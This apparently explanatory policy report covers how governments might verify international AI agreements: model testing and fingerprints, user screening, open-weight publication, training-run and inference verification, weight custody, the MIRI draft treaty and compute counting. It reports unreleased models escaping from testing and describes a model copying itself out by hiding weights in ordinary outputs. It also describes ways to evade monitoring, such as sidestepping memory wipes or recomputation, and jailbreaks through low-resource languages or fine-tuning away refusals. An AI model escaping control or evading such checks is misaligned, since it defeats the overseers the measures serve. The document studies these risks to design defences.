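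Even a fair test reveals sensitive information. If a Chinese inspector learned that an unreleased American model could break into well-defended networks, China would also learn about American offensive power. Reporting only a pass or a fail would reveal less, although a fail in the cyber category would still be informative.

Inspectors could rely partly on domestic regulators. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can verify their claims. A foreign inspector might then review the regulator's work and need to see much less of the company's work. This would suit allies, but a rival would accept it only if it believed the regulator was willing to rule against a leading company from the regulator's own country.

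### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A company could pass the test with one model and then serve another. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues propose a model fingerprint, a short string computed from the model's weights. Inspectors record the fingerprint during the test, and the chips that serve customers later report the fingerprint of whatever model they have loaded. If the two match, the customers are using the tested weights. An agreement could also ban running any model with an unknown fingerprint on the inspected chips.

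The same weights can behave quite differently if the company changes the filters or lets the model think for longer about each question. Harack and colleagues therefore describe an "inference plan", in which the company declares the fingerprint, the machines, the permitted topics, the maximum computing per answer and the rules for each group of customers. A plan listing only the fingerprint and the machines would be enough to check a simple rule, such as "only tested models may serve customers".

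This check exposes little about users because nobody has to read their conversations, but it does reveal to the inspector which machines a company uses and how often it changes its models. Updates complicate the check because even a small change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. The agreement would have to specify which updates require a full new test, and companies in a hurry will argue that their updates should be exempt.

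Checking fingerprints also reveals nothing about machines outside the system. A company could serve the tested model to the public while using an undeclared site to serve a more dangerous one to a few favoured customers.

### Screening users and their questions

An agreement could require companies to block certain topics, or to limit sensitive abilities to approved users, such as security researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them. Harack and colleagues also mention a more unusual rule that would restrict a service to a single language, because users can sometimes get past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. This rule would also shut out everyone who speaks only one of those languages.

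A verifier can check the screening without reading everything by sampling exchanges at random, much as it would sample declared computing jobs. The company has to make a cryptographic commitment to every record before the verifier picks any. If the company also saved the random numbers the model used, the verifier could rerun the model and should get exactly the same answer.

Randomly sampling records can expose a company that repeatedly turns off a safeguard, but it is unlikely to catch a single act of misuse. Suppose a company secretly turns off its biology filter for 1% of exchanges, and each record shows whether the filter ran. A random sample of 300 records would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing this. Now suppose the filter always runs, but one terrorist gets past it in one of a billion exchanges. A sample of a million records would have a 0.1% chance of including that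 exchange, and the verifier would still have to recognise it.

Sampling therefore helps a foreign government check a company, but it is a very poor way to find a dangerous user. Companies are better placed to find one because they can look for patterns across all their accounts. It makes sense for an agreement to verify that companies run the agreed filters and investigate suspicious accounts, and to leave dangerous users to the companies and the police.

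A foreign inspector who reads even 300 conversations may see medical problems, business plans or a government's secrets. An automated check in a neutral data centre would reveal less, but moving the records there takes time, and the company could break the rules until the results came back. The exact filter rules are sensitive too, because a government that knows what a filter blocks also has a good idea of what it lets through.

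### Published weights

Checks on deployment can do a lot to prevent misuse of hosted models. They have no effect on a copy on someone else's computer, which, as AISI points out, the developer can never repair or withdraw. For models that others can download, the decisive check is therefore the one made at release.

Published models, usually called open-weight models, are not far behind the best closed ones.

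| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by counting how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, so the true gap could be larger. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The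 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. Barry's newer estimate for GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is a little longer, so it is not clear that the gap is still shrinking.

Defenders can use this delay to prepare, because a dangerous result from a closed model is an early warning about what anyone may be able to download within the year. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models had followed four to seven months later, they would have reached that level between August and November, though AISI warned that its results could not predict this.

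An agreement could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that fails the agreed tests when its safeguards are removed. Violations would be easy to prove, because any government can download a published model and test it, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But by then other people have copies, so the developer would have to submit the model for testing before publication. Once the model is published, anyone could check that the public file's fingerprint matches the tested file's. This is one of the least intrusive checks in the pipeline, because it involves no users and the weights are about to become public anyway.

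Some developers publish capable models with weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Stronger refusals would stop some careless or lazy users, but not a group willing to train the model to stop refusing.

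Developers might one day publish models that resist such retraining. Harack and colleagues mention early work on models that would take about as much computing power to fine-tune as to train from scratch. But this resistance would also keep inspectors from uncovering hidden abilities and users from correcting faults.

Some people use open-weight models through companies that host them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled for software developers at the end of March. An agreement could require hosts of this size to screen requests as OpenAI or Anthropic would. That would make misuse less convenient for ordinary criminals. But a well-organised group could avoid this screening by renting or buying its own chips, and some open-weight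 models are small enough to run on a personal device, as *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out.

The objections to limiting publication are serious. People can run open-weight models without sending their data to the developer, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would not affect that model, but it would affect the strongest general models, which many businesses and researchers most want.

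Neither large AI power seems ready for such a rule. Mozilla says that Washington considered banning open-weight models during the summer but decided against it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) says that Chinese developers are the world's default source of open-weight models, and proposes a legal safe harbour for such models in the United States. Hedlin also fears losing the field to China, and wants the American government to prioritize safer open-weight models. In China, Xi called for openness and sharing in a July speech, but also for security and control. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

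If American companies stopped publishing powerful models and Chinese companies did not, terrorists would use the Chinese models. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone and a fairly good one for a joint rule.

### Distillation

Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, another developer can copy some of the model's abilities by training a new model on the answers the company sells. This is called distillation. The new model can be much smaller, and it may not have the original's safeguards.

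In October 2026, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes large volumes of requests allegedly meant to extract the models' reasoning. Anthropic's response included preventing users from editing conversation history. The case shows why it helps to look across accounts, since each request might have seemed harmless by itself. It doesn't show how much was extracted before Anthropic noticed.

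*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concludes that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from. How much it would slow them is hard to say, because the delays in the table don't show how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation and how much from their own research.

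An agreement against misuse should base the duty to test on what a developer plans to release, because a small model distilled from a larger one may fall below any limit on training compute. Inspectors would have far more models to consider, and would need a quick, inexpensive test to decide which ones need a full test. Verifying a ban on distillation would be harder, because an inspector would need customers' identities and request histories from the company whose model was copied, and training data from the company suspected of copying it. Those companies may be in different countries, since American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models.

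### Reporting incidents

Some misuse will get past every check. An agreement can require companies or governments to report it, so that others can block the same user or fix the same weakness. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One of these tools is voluntary reporting, in which states report more than their agreements require. An AI version could include incidents, known cases of misuse and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards. Krawec rates its feasibility as medium because it depends on companies being willing to report.

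If a company reports no misuse, a verifier can't tell from the report whether there was none or the company never looked. An inspector would have to see how the company searches for misuse, and perhaps plant test accounts to find out whether it notices them. Krawec also suggests a public database of news, leaks and research papers about AI, which would need nobody's permission and could reveal incidents that a company had not reported.

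Detailed reports can themselves be dangerous because they may describe an unrepaired software flaw or identify a victim. Governments will also hold back anything that reveals how their intelligence services learned of an attack. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September does not settle how reports should handle such details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

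### Cyber operations and weapons

A state's own cyber unit needs few people and perhaps few chips. Baker and colleagues do not study such small-scale use, but acknowledge that it may be dangerous. They think security features in chips, or network taps, might eventually reveal it. Interviews and whistleblowers probably would not, and a small job could use less power than a power meter's margin of error. Even with a full record, an inspector would have to distinguish an attack from a test of the state's own defences.

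Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans rather than AI should stay in charge of major military decisions, but Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They consider four things a state might try to prove.

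A state could try to show that the AI in a drone has no way to fire the weapon. An inspector would need the hardware design, and almost any detail of that design could help an enemy defeat the drone. The state could also cheat by letting a computer elsewhere send the order to fire, though the drone would then depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

A state could instead try to show that the device has too little memory, power or computing capacity to act on its own. As before, the inspector would learn a great deal about the weapon, and the state might change the hardware after the visit.

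One option is to test the model in a data centre and then prove that the same model is inside the weapon, but armies update their software often, and an update after the inspection could replace the model. Harack and colleagues suggest that the device could encrypt the model with its own key and report a fingerprint. Inspectors could then check the weapon later, perhaps even from its wreckage, without being able to read the model. As far as the researchers know, nobody has built the necessary hardware, and building it might take several years. A stricter design would bind one model permanently to one device, but then the army could not update the model.

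Finally, a state could try to prove that it *used* the weapon lawfully. A chip might shut the weapon down if the weapon broke a rule, much as civilian satellite-navigation receivers must switch off above certain speeds or heights to prevent their use in missiles. But few armies would accept a weapon that might stop working in battle. The weapon could instead keep a log for neutral analysts to examine after the war, with commitments sent out earlier to prevent changes to the log, but a device on a mission of months or years may not have enough storage. Someone would also have to translate the laws of war into rules that a program could apply. Otherwise, human evaluators would have to read the logs and would learn military secrets.

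So far, governments mostly interpret the rules for their own weapons themselves and show other states very little. For now, an agreement could more realistically verify rules for civilian services and published models. It could treat military promises as statements of intent, which each side would check as far as its intelligence services can.

### Which layers to check

For misuse, the order of the layers by capability relevance is almost the reverse of their order by observability.

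| Rank by relevance | Layer | What it tells a government about misuse | How well another state can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use | Whether someone is getting dangerous help | Hardly at all, and there may be no record |
| 2 | Model weights | Whether anyone can still refuse a request | Publication is obvious, theft and secret transfers are not |
| 3 | Deployment | Whether the safeguards are running | Fairly well for declared services |
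| 4 | Testing | What the model could help people do | Well, if the developer cooperates |
| 5 | Training run | That a new model may soon need testing | Partly, with access to the data centre |
| 6 | Chips and compute | Very little | Best of all |

The best compromise is probably to test models before release and keep their weights secure until they pass. Testing ranks only fourth for relevance, but inspectors can do it in time and without access to users' conversations, and it involves fairly few frontier developers. Weight security matters because people could otherwise steal a model that failed the tests and misuse it.

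The main argument against this combination is that a test can only find what its designers thought to look for. Users may discover dangerous abilities months later, or combine a model with tools that the inspectors did not have. The company can then add a filter to a hosted model, but mistakes with published weights are permanent, so they accumulate. If developers submit ten dangerous models for publication over several years, and the tests have an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

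That is a reason to set a stricter pass mark for publication than for hosting. An agreement could also require a developer to host a powerful model for some months before publishing it, so that the company can discover misuse while it can still respond. Developers of open-weight models would object to the delay, with some justification, because a model only three months behind the frontier loses much of its value if it has to wait six months. The waiting period would also protect nobody if a capable developer in a country outside the agreement published a similar model in the meantime.

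## Preventing loss of control by checking training runs and model weights

Testing a model before release can prevent much misuse, but it comes too late to prevent loss of control, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. The OpenAI models that escaped from testing in July 2026 were unreleased, and Taylor adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

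A model starts to act while it is still in training. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. Many of these tasks involve writing and running programs, so even an unfinished model needs some access to computers. Internal deployment begins once the model is good enough for the developer's own staff to use. They may let it write research code, run experiments or prepare training data for its successor. It may have more access to the company's systems than any customer's copy would, and few outsiders know it exists.

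An agreement could also require approval for these earlier uses. A sample rule in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would require approval of every AI system before deployment, including deployment inside the company. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests instead that companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research. Inspectors could use company logs to check compliance with either rule. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that these logs record the model, the user and any research jobs that the model started. Neither rule would cover what a model does during its own training.

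Many people in the AI industry favour approval based on a safety case, which is a company's argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company has to stop development until it has answered them. Westover points out that even with a perfect test of whether a deployment would be harmful, a thief could still take a model that the company had judged too dangerous to use, or the recipe for making it. Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expected.

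Real auditors have no such box, and Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models. Companies also have less reason to run revealing tests if a bad result might force them to stop. These are good reasons not to rely on deployment approval alone, but weaker reasons to drop it, because a rule that covered internal use could still stop a company from giving a model more access after it had misbehaved in training.

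### What counts as one training run

Training runs have no clear boundaries. A developer may train a model for two months, change the data, continue from a saved copy, and then train several specialised versions of the result. If an agreement treated each stage as a separate run, the developer could stay under any limit by stopping and restarting.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that broadly defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights by a learning or search method. This includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge collection of data, and post-training, which is everything afterwards, such as fine-tuning. The limit is meant to apply to total training compute, so restarting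 a run doesn't reset the count. The treaty counts operations both as the actual number and as the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and uses the higher figure, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to a different number format.

Some computations are hard to classify. In reinforcement learning, chips can spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which is inference, and adjust the weights only afterwards. An agreement that counted only the adjustments would miss a large part of the run. A developer might also have one model write the training data for another. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count that computation toward the new model's total, and if they did, inspectors would have to trace where the data came from.

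### Monitoring declared runs

Under the MIRI draft, a government must report any training run of monitored size to a technical body before the run starts, with all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and they check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The power to pause is the most useful of these measures for preventing loss of control, because inspectors could act on an early checkpoint instead of a finished model.

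Inspectors also need to know that the training run on the chips is the one reported. Another sample rule in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would require developers to commit cryptographically to every checkpoint and to the training data used between checkpoints, without revealing either. A verifier could then pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the first with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the second.

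Suppose a run has 1,000 such intervals and the verifier repeats 30 of them. If the developer secretly changed the data in 100 intervals, the chance of picking at least one of these is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the developer changed only one, the chance is 3%. Repeating intervals takes a lot of compute. For a run on 10,000 H100s that lasts 90 days, repeating 3% of the work would keep 300 trusted H100s busy for the same 90 days. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches, and a careful cheat might hide a change among them.

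The draft would let supervised inspectors from a rival country see developers' training code and data, and would let each of the two governments block the other's training runs. A government could use that veto to delay a competitor's product as easily as to stop a dangerous model.

### Ruling out undeclared runs on known chips

An operator could report one training run honestly and conduct another in secret on the same chips. Accounting for all the chip-hours limits how large the secret run could be, but a dishonest operator might claim that those hours were spent serving customers. *A system overview* therefore proposes recording the data sent between the machines.

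As in Harack and colleagues' plan, devices in the network would produce cryptographic commitments to the traffic, but here the confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The operator would keep the traffic and a list of what each stretch contained, such as a customer's question or the model's answer. The verifier would name a random stretch, and the operator would feed it into a sealed computer for checking. To hide a training run, an operator would have to disguise the run's traffic without knowing which stretches the verifier would pick.

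The devices would fit onto existing data centres, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware they monitor, and neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Both sides would still need guards, sensors and regular inspections to make sure nobody had rewired anything. Mismatches could have innocent causes, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, so governments would need an agreed procedure for telling a fault from a violation.

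Random checks rely on deterrence. A state that wants to stay undetected should refrain from cheating if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain. A developer who loses control of a model by accident has not weighed the penalty against the gain, so random checks can only supplement approval in advance.

These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that developers can use hidden compute to evade nearly every restriction on AI research, including a delay on internal deployment.

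### Why a weights file is harder to control than a warhead

The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years. Counting worked because a missile is a large object in one place, and destroying it leaves one fewer. Copies of a model's weights are harder to count. A trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and copying the file leaves the original unchanged. The developer also makes many copies for backups and for each group of chips that runs the model, and every checkpoint is a copy of a slightly less finished version. Destroying 99 of 100 copies leaves the model as usable as before.

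An agreement could instead limit the places that may hold the weights. Inspectors might check the claim that a model exists only on machines at three named sites by watching what leaves those sites. The speed of the outgoing connection matters a great deal, because sending 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which is long enough for somebody to notice.

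A site that serves many customers needs a faster connection than that, so someone could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Inspectors could counter this by recomputing a sample of the answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers recomputation precise enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. If that means a share of the outgoing traffic, a site sending out 1 terabyte of text a day could hide about 100 megabytes in it. At that rate, smuggling out the whole file would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

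Such limits would work against a foreign spy, a disloyal employee and a model that tries to copy itself, since all of them have to move the same large file. They would not stop someone from carrying a storage drive off the site, so the site would also need guards and searches. They would also do little to protect training methods, which take up far less space. Westover thinks foreign states could steal such methods from AI companies today, and wants American companies to become secure against attacks by other states.

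It is harder to prove that a model's weights have been deleted than to prove custody of them. If inspectors find that a model is too dangerous to keep, they could check that a machine no longer holds it by filling the machine's entire memory with random data and then having the machine return the data. A machine that returns every bit has no room left for the weights. But this test does not cover machines that the inspectors have not seen, and a backup drive can sit unpowered in a cupboard for years. The developer could also train the model again from the same code and data. Inspectors would have fairly good grounds to believe in the deletion if they had watched every copy since the start of the training run, but if they arrived after the run had ended, they would mostly have to trust the developer.

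### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would avoid these problems by preventing the dangerous weights from existing. Their draft would bar any state from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until researchers know how to build such AI safely, which they think could take decades.

| Subject | Rule | How members would check it |
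|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval and monitoring above 10²² | Reports in advance, inspectors at the site, checkpoints |
| Existing chips | All but the smallest clusters in declared sites | A register, site visits, short-notice inspections |
| New chips | Tracking from the factory to a declared site | Monitoring of factories, with a halt to production where this fails |
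| Use of chips | No forbidden training or research | Inspectors at the site, limits on links between chips, shutdown where checks fail |
| Research | No work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Interviews, whistleblowers, national intelligence |

Members would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared sites and register every chip there. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger site and use it remotely. People could keep using today's models. Many have public weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent their use, so they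 would ban only large amounts of further training.

The limits on research are the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 240 in five years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. Single discoveries can also cause sudden drops. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. MIRI would restrict research in areas including more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites and better AI chips, but research on uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

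Scher and colleagues think these limits are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough to interview. An unfamiliar method in a declared training run would also be evidence of forbidden research. These limits still seem the hardest part of the draft to verify. A new training method may exist only in a few people's heads, and companies increasingly have AI models do research, which leaves fewer people to interview.

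A government suspected of a violation would have five days to answer questions. If the agreement's council confirmed the violation, it could require more monitoring, make the government give up chips or call for sanctions. Against a determined attempt to build superintelligence, members could go as far as narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Except in an emergency, they would have to try other means first. They would also have to limit the harm to others, explain their reasons in public and stop when the forbidden work stopped. A member would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

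The council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, including on whether to approve short-notice inspections. As drafted, this seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, even when the other most wants one. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep checking each other with their own intelligence services, so much of the assurance would come from outside the joint body.

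They also admit several drawbacks. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. Central control of chips and a register of researchers could help an authoritarian government. They respond that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a worse concentration of power. They recognise that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and MIRI outlines a gradual path to one, starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

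### The case for acting before dangerous weights exist

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they settle for limiting compute because inspectors can measure it in advance. Since nobody knows which run will produce a dangerous model, they want a limit well below the level where they expect danger. Governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, but lowering one that was too high will not remove the weights already trained.

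Once dangerous weights exist, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, and inference needs far fewer chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold a 1-terabyte model, which is fewer than the 16 that the draft allows outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have to look for two servers instead of thousands of chips running for weeks. Scher and colleagues add that a model able to automate AI research could find more efficient training methods and so weaken the limits on hardware.

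The weakness of this argument is that it assumes governments will act before such models exist, and Scher and colleagues wrote it in November 2025. A year later, Westover proposed stopgaps, including one that would stop companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. This is the kind of control on inference that Scher and colleagues hoped to make unnecessary. If Westover is right that existing models make it necessary, an agreement now needs controls on both training and inference. A ban on larger training runs would still be worthwhile because it would prevent more capable models, but it would not affect models that companies have already trained.

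Some developers would object that stopping early removes the best tool for making AI safe, because they hope that models somewhat better than today's will do much of the research on how to control their successors. Scher and colleagues reply that these models might not be good enough at this research, or might themselves be impossible to control. Westover suggests that it might similarly be better to continue until models can help protect a company's systems, and then pause. Both plans depend on developers being able to stop at a chosen point, even though competitors are close behind and nobody can say in advance which training run will go too far.

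### Inference-only verification

Data centres could keep serving customers during a halt to training if their operators could prove that the chips were running only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes this from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits. According to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the tools for inference-only verification are not ready. A pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Once ready, the tools would make it possible to turn the data centres back on.

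The operator first commits to a file of weights that nobody may change. A verifier then regenerates a random sample of the recorded answers and adds up the chip time, as for any other declared job. If someone has secretly trained the model further, some of the answers will differ. If a large amount of chip time is unaccounted for, it could have been used for secret training.

Repeating a sample of a model's answers takes much less computing power than repeating its training. A verifier who repeats one answer in a thousand needs about a thousandth of the computing power used to produce them all. The check is also quicker than the original work, because a model writes an answer one piece at a time, while a verifier who has the whole answer can check all the pieces together. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as prediction alone, because the chips must also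 work out how each weight should change, and a large training run repeats this for trillions of pieces.

Training and answering differ even more in how much data they move. An answer of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes. When many chips train a model with a trillion weights together, they have to combine the changes they have each calculated for every weight, normally at every step of the run. At 16 bits per weight, that is 2 terabytes each time, over 300 million times as much data as the answer. The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips would therefore block ordinary training but let answers through.

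Inspectors could also wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. An operator running a frozen model could simply reload the same file, but one running secret training would lose the latest progress unless they could first save the new weights elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a few minutes would be too short to finish uploading them.

Reinforcement learning is harder to exclude because much of it looks like inference. A cheater could use a monitored data centre to generate a model's attempts at tasks, pass them off as answers to customers, and send them to a hidden site that adjusts the weights. Recomputing outputs is meant to prevent this by leaving almost no room to hide data in the traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that either memory wipes or sufficiently precise recomputation would probably make training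 infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that finding a way around them would take at least a year.

That guess assumes that AI does not greatly speed up the search for a way around the measures. But inference-only verification leaves approved models running, and unless the agreement also restricts how people use them, a government could put thousands of copies to work on finding one. A year would still be useful, because the measures might take about another year to put in place, which would give governments two years in total to develop better ones.

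Cryptography may eventually replace some of the recomputation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove mathematically that a given answer came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on AI development. They could reduce the need for a computer that both sides trust, but a proof covers only one answer, so inspectors would still have to account for what the chips did the rest of the time.

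### Whether to verify inference first

The strongest practical reason to verify inference before training is that the methods for inference should be ready sooner. Lui reports that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for how the United States should handle superintelligence, follows this order. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and let each other see all AI research. Either side could then object to a particular line of work, and the two might agree to ban it.

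Lui warned on 1 December 2026 against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into verifying inference. Inference-only verification suits a global pause on training, while training verification would let some training continue. Lui does not call inference-only verification useless or recommend going straight to training verification, which Lui thinks is arguably more demanding.

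Whether inspectors can verify training as well as inference could matter a great deal in negotiations. If they can verify only inference, governments have to choose between a complete halt to training and a limit that nobody can check. A government that already sees rules as a threat to its lead would find a complete halt harder to accept. A halt would also stop developers from correcting a faulty model by training it further, and stop many safety researchers from training the small models they need for experiments. The MIRI draft permits training of moderate size and allows exceptions for uses such as medicine, so it could not work with inference-only verification. If a pause ended before training verification was ready, governments could not check that training restarted slowly.

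Lui's warning therefore seems right as advice on how to divide the effort, and it doesn't rule out using inference checks first. Some of the equipment would serve both purposes, since network records and sealed computers can provide evidence about either training or inference. Training is harder to verify mainly because it requires repeating parts of very large runs and deciding which kinds of training to permit.

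Plan A has another open problem that checks on declared sites cannot solve. The plan would make advances in algorithms public, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, questions this assumption. Anthropic had just disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Hidden clusters might therefore already be large enough for dangerous use. Vladimir Nesov replies that the disclosure covers only most of the models, and that the most capable ones, such as Mythos, may have used more.

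A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers would need about 146 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster of that size is near the limit of what analysts can find by satellite. Its operators would also need data and expertise, but under Plan A they could read about the methods. MIRI's restrictions on research would make such a cluster less dangerous, but they would also remove the openness that lets Plan A's members see what their rivals are doing.

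### Which layers to check

For loss of control, the most relevant layers lie in the middle of the development pipeline, before the public gets access to the model.

| Rank by relevance | Layer | What it tells a government about loss of control | How well another state can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training run | Whether a more capable model is on its way, while someone can still stop it | Fairly well on known chips with access, badly elsewhere |
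| 2 | Deployment inside the company | What the model can reach, and who can switch it off | Only through the company's logs and staff |
| 3 | Model weights | Whether every copy is on a machine that people control | Declared sites well, extra copies hardly at all |
| 4 | Testing | Whether the model has dangerous abilities or resists control | Well if the developer cooperates, but only once there is a model to test |
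| 5 | Chips and compute | Where a forbidden run could take place | Best of all, except for small sites |
| 6 | Public deployment and use | Mostly what has gone wrong after release | Products easily, conversations hardly at all |

The best compromise between relevance and observability is to check what known chips are doing, starting with proof that they run only approved models. This comes close to the most relevant layer because it can show that no large training run is happening at the monitored sites. It also relies on data centres, which other states can find more easily than anything else in the table. Counting and tracking chips ranks only fifth for relevance, but this approach depends on it, because checking known sites gives cheats a reason to build secret ones.

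The approval process must also be reliable, because records showing that a data centre ran only approved models give no protection if one of those models should not have been approved. Inspectors should therefore pay special attention to models that a company uses in its own research, and check which systems those models can reach and whether staff can shut them down. If an approved model later turns out to be dangerous, the same records would show which declared machines hold it, and operators could switch those machines off.

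## Limiting a race by counting total compute

A government that fears losing an AI race wants to know what its rival could do next year, and it can learn little about that from a limit on individual training runs. If an agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival with a million H100-equivalents could obey the limit and still run thousands of small experiments to find better training methods. It could also use the chips to run a model it already has. A model of 1 terabyte fits on 13 H100s, so a million of them could hold about 77,000 copies, each answering many requests at once. If those copies wrote software or looked for flaws in foreign networks, the rival would gain power without any new training run. And if it decided to leave the agreement, it could use all the chips for one huge run.

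An owner can switch chips between these jobs within days, but adding chips takes much longer because somebody has to make them and build a data centre with enough power. A count of the whole compute stock therefore stays accurate for longer than a report on what the chips are doing, and the total limits what a rival can do with any mix of jobs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives a related reason for checking compute. Frontier AI requires it, and the board expects developers to depend on it more as their systems gain abilities.

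### When holding back is rational

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether restraint is rational depends on how a government ranks four outcomes. The scores in this table are invented, and higher is better for the government choosing.

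| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
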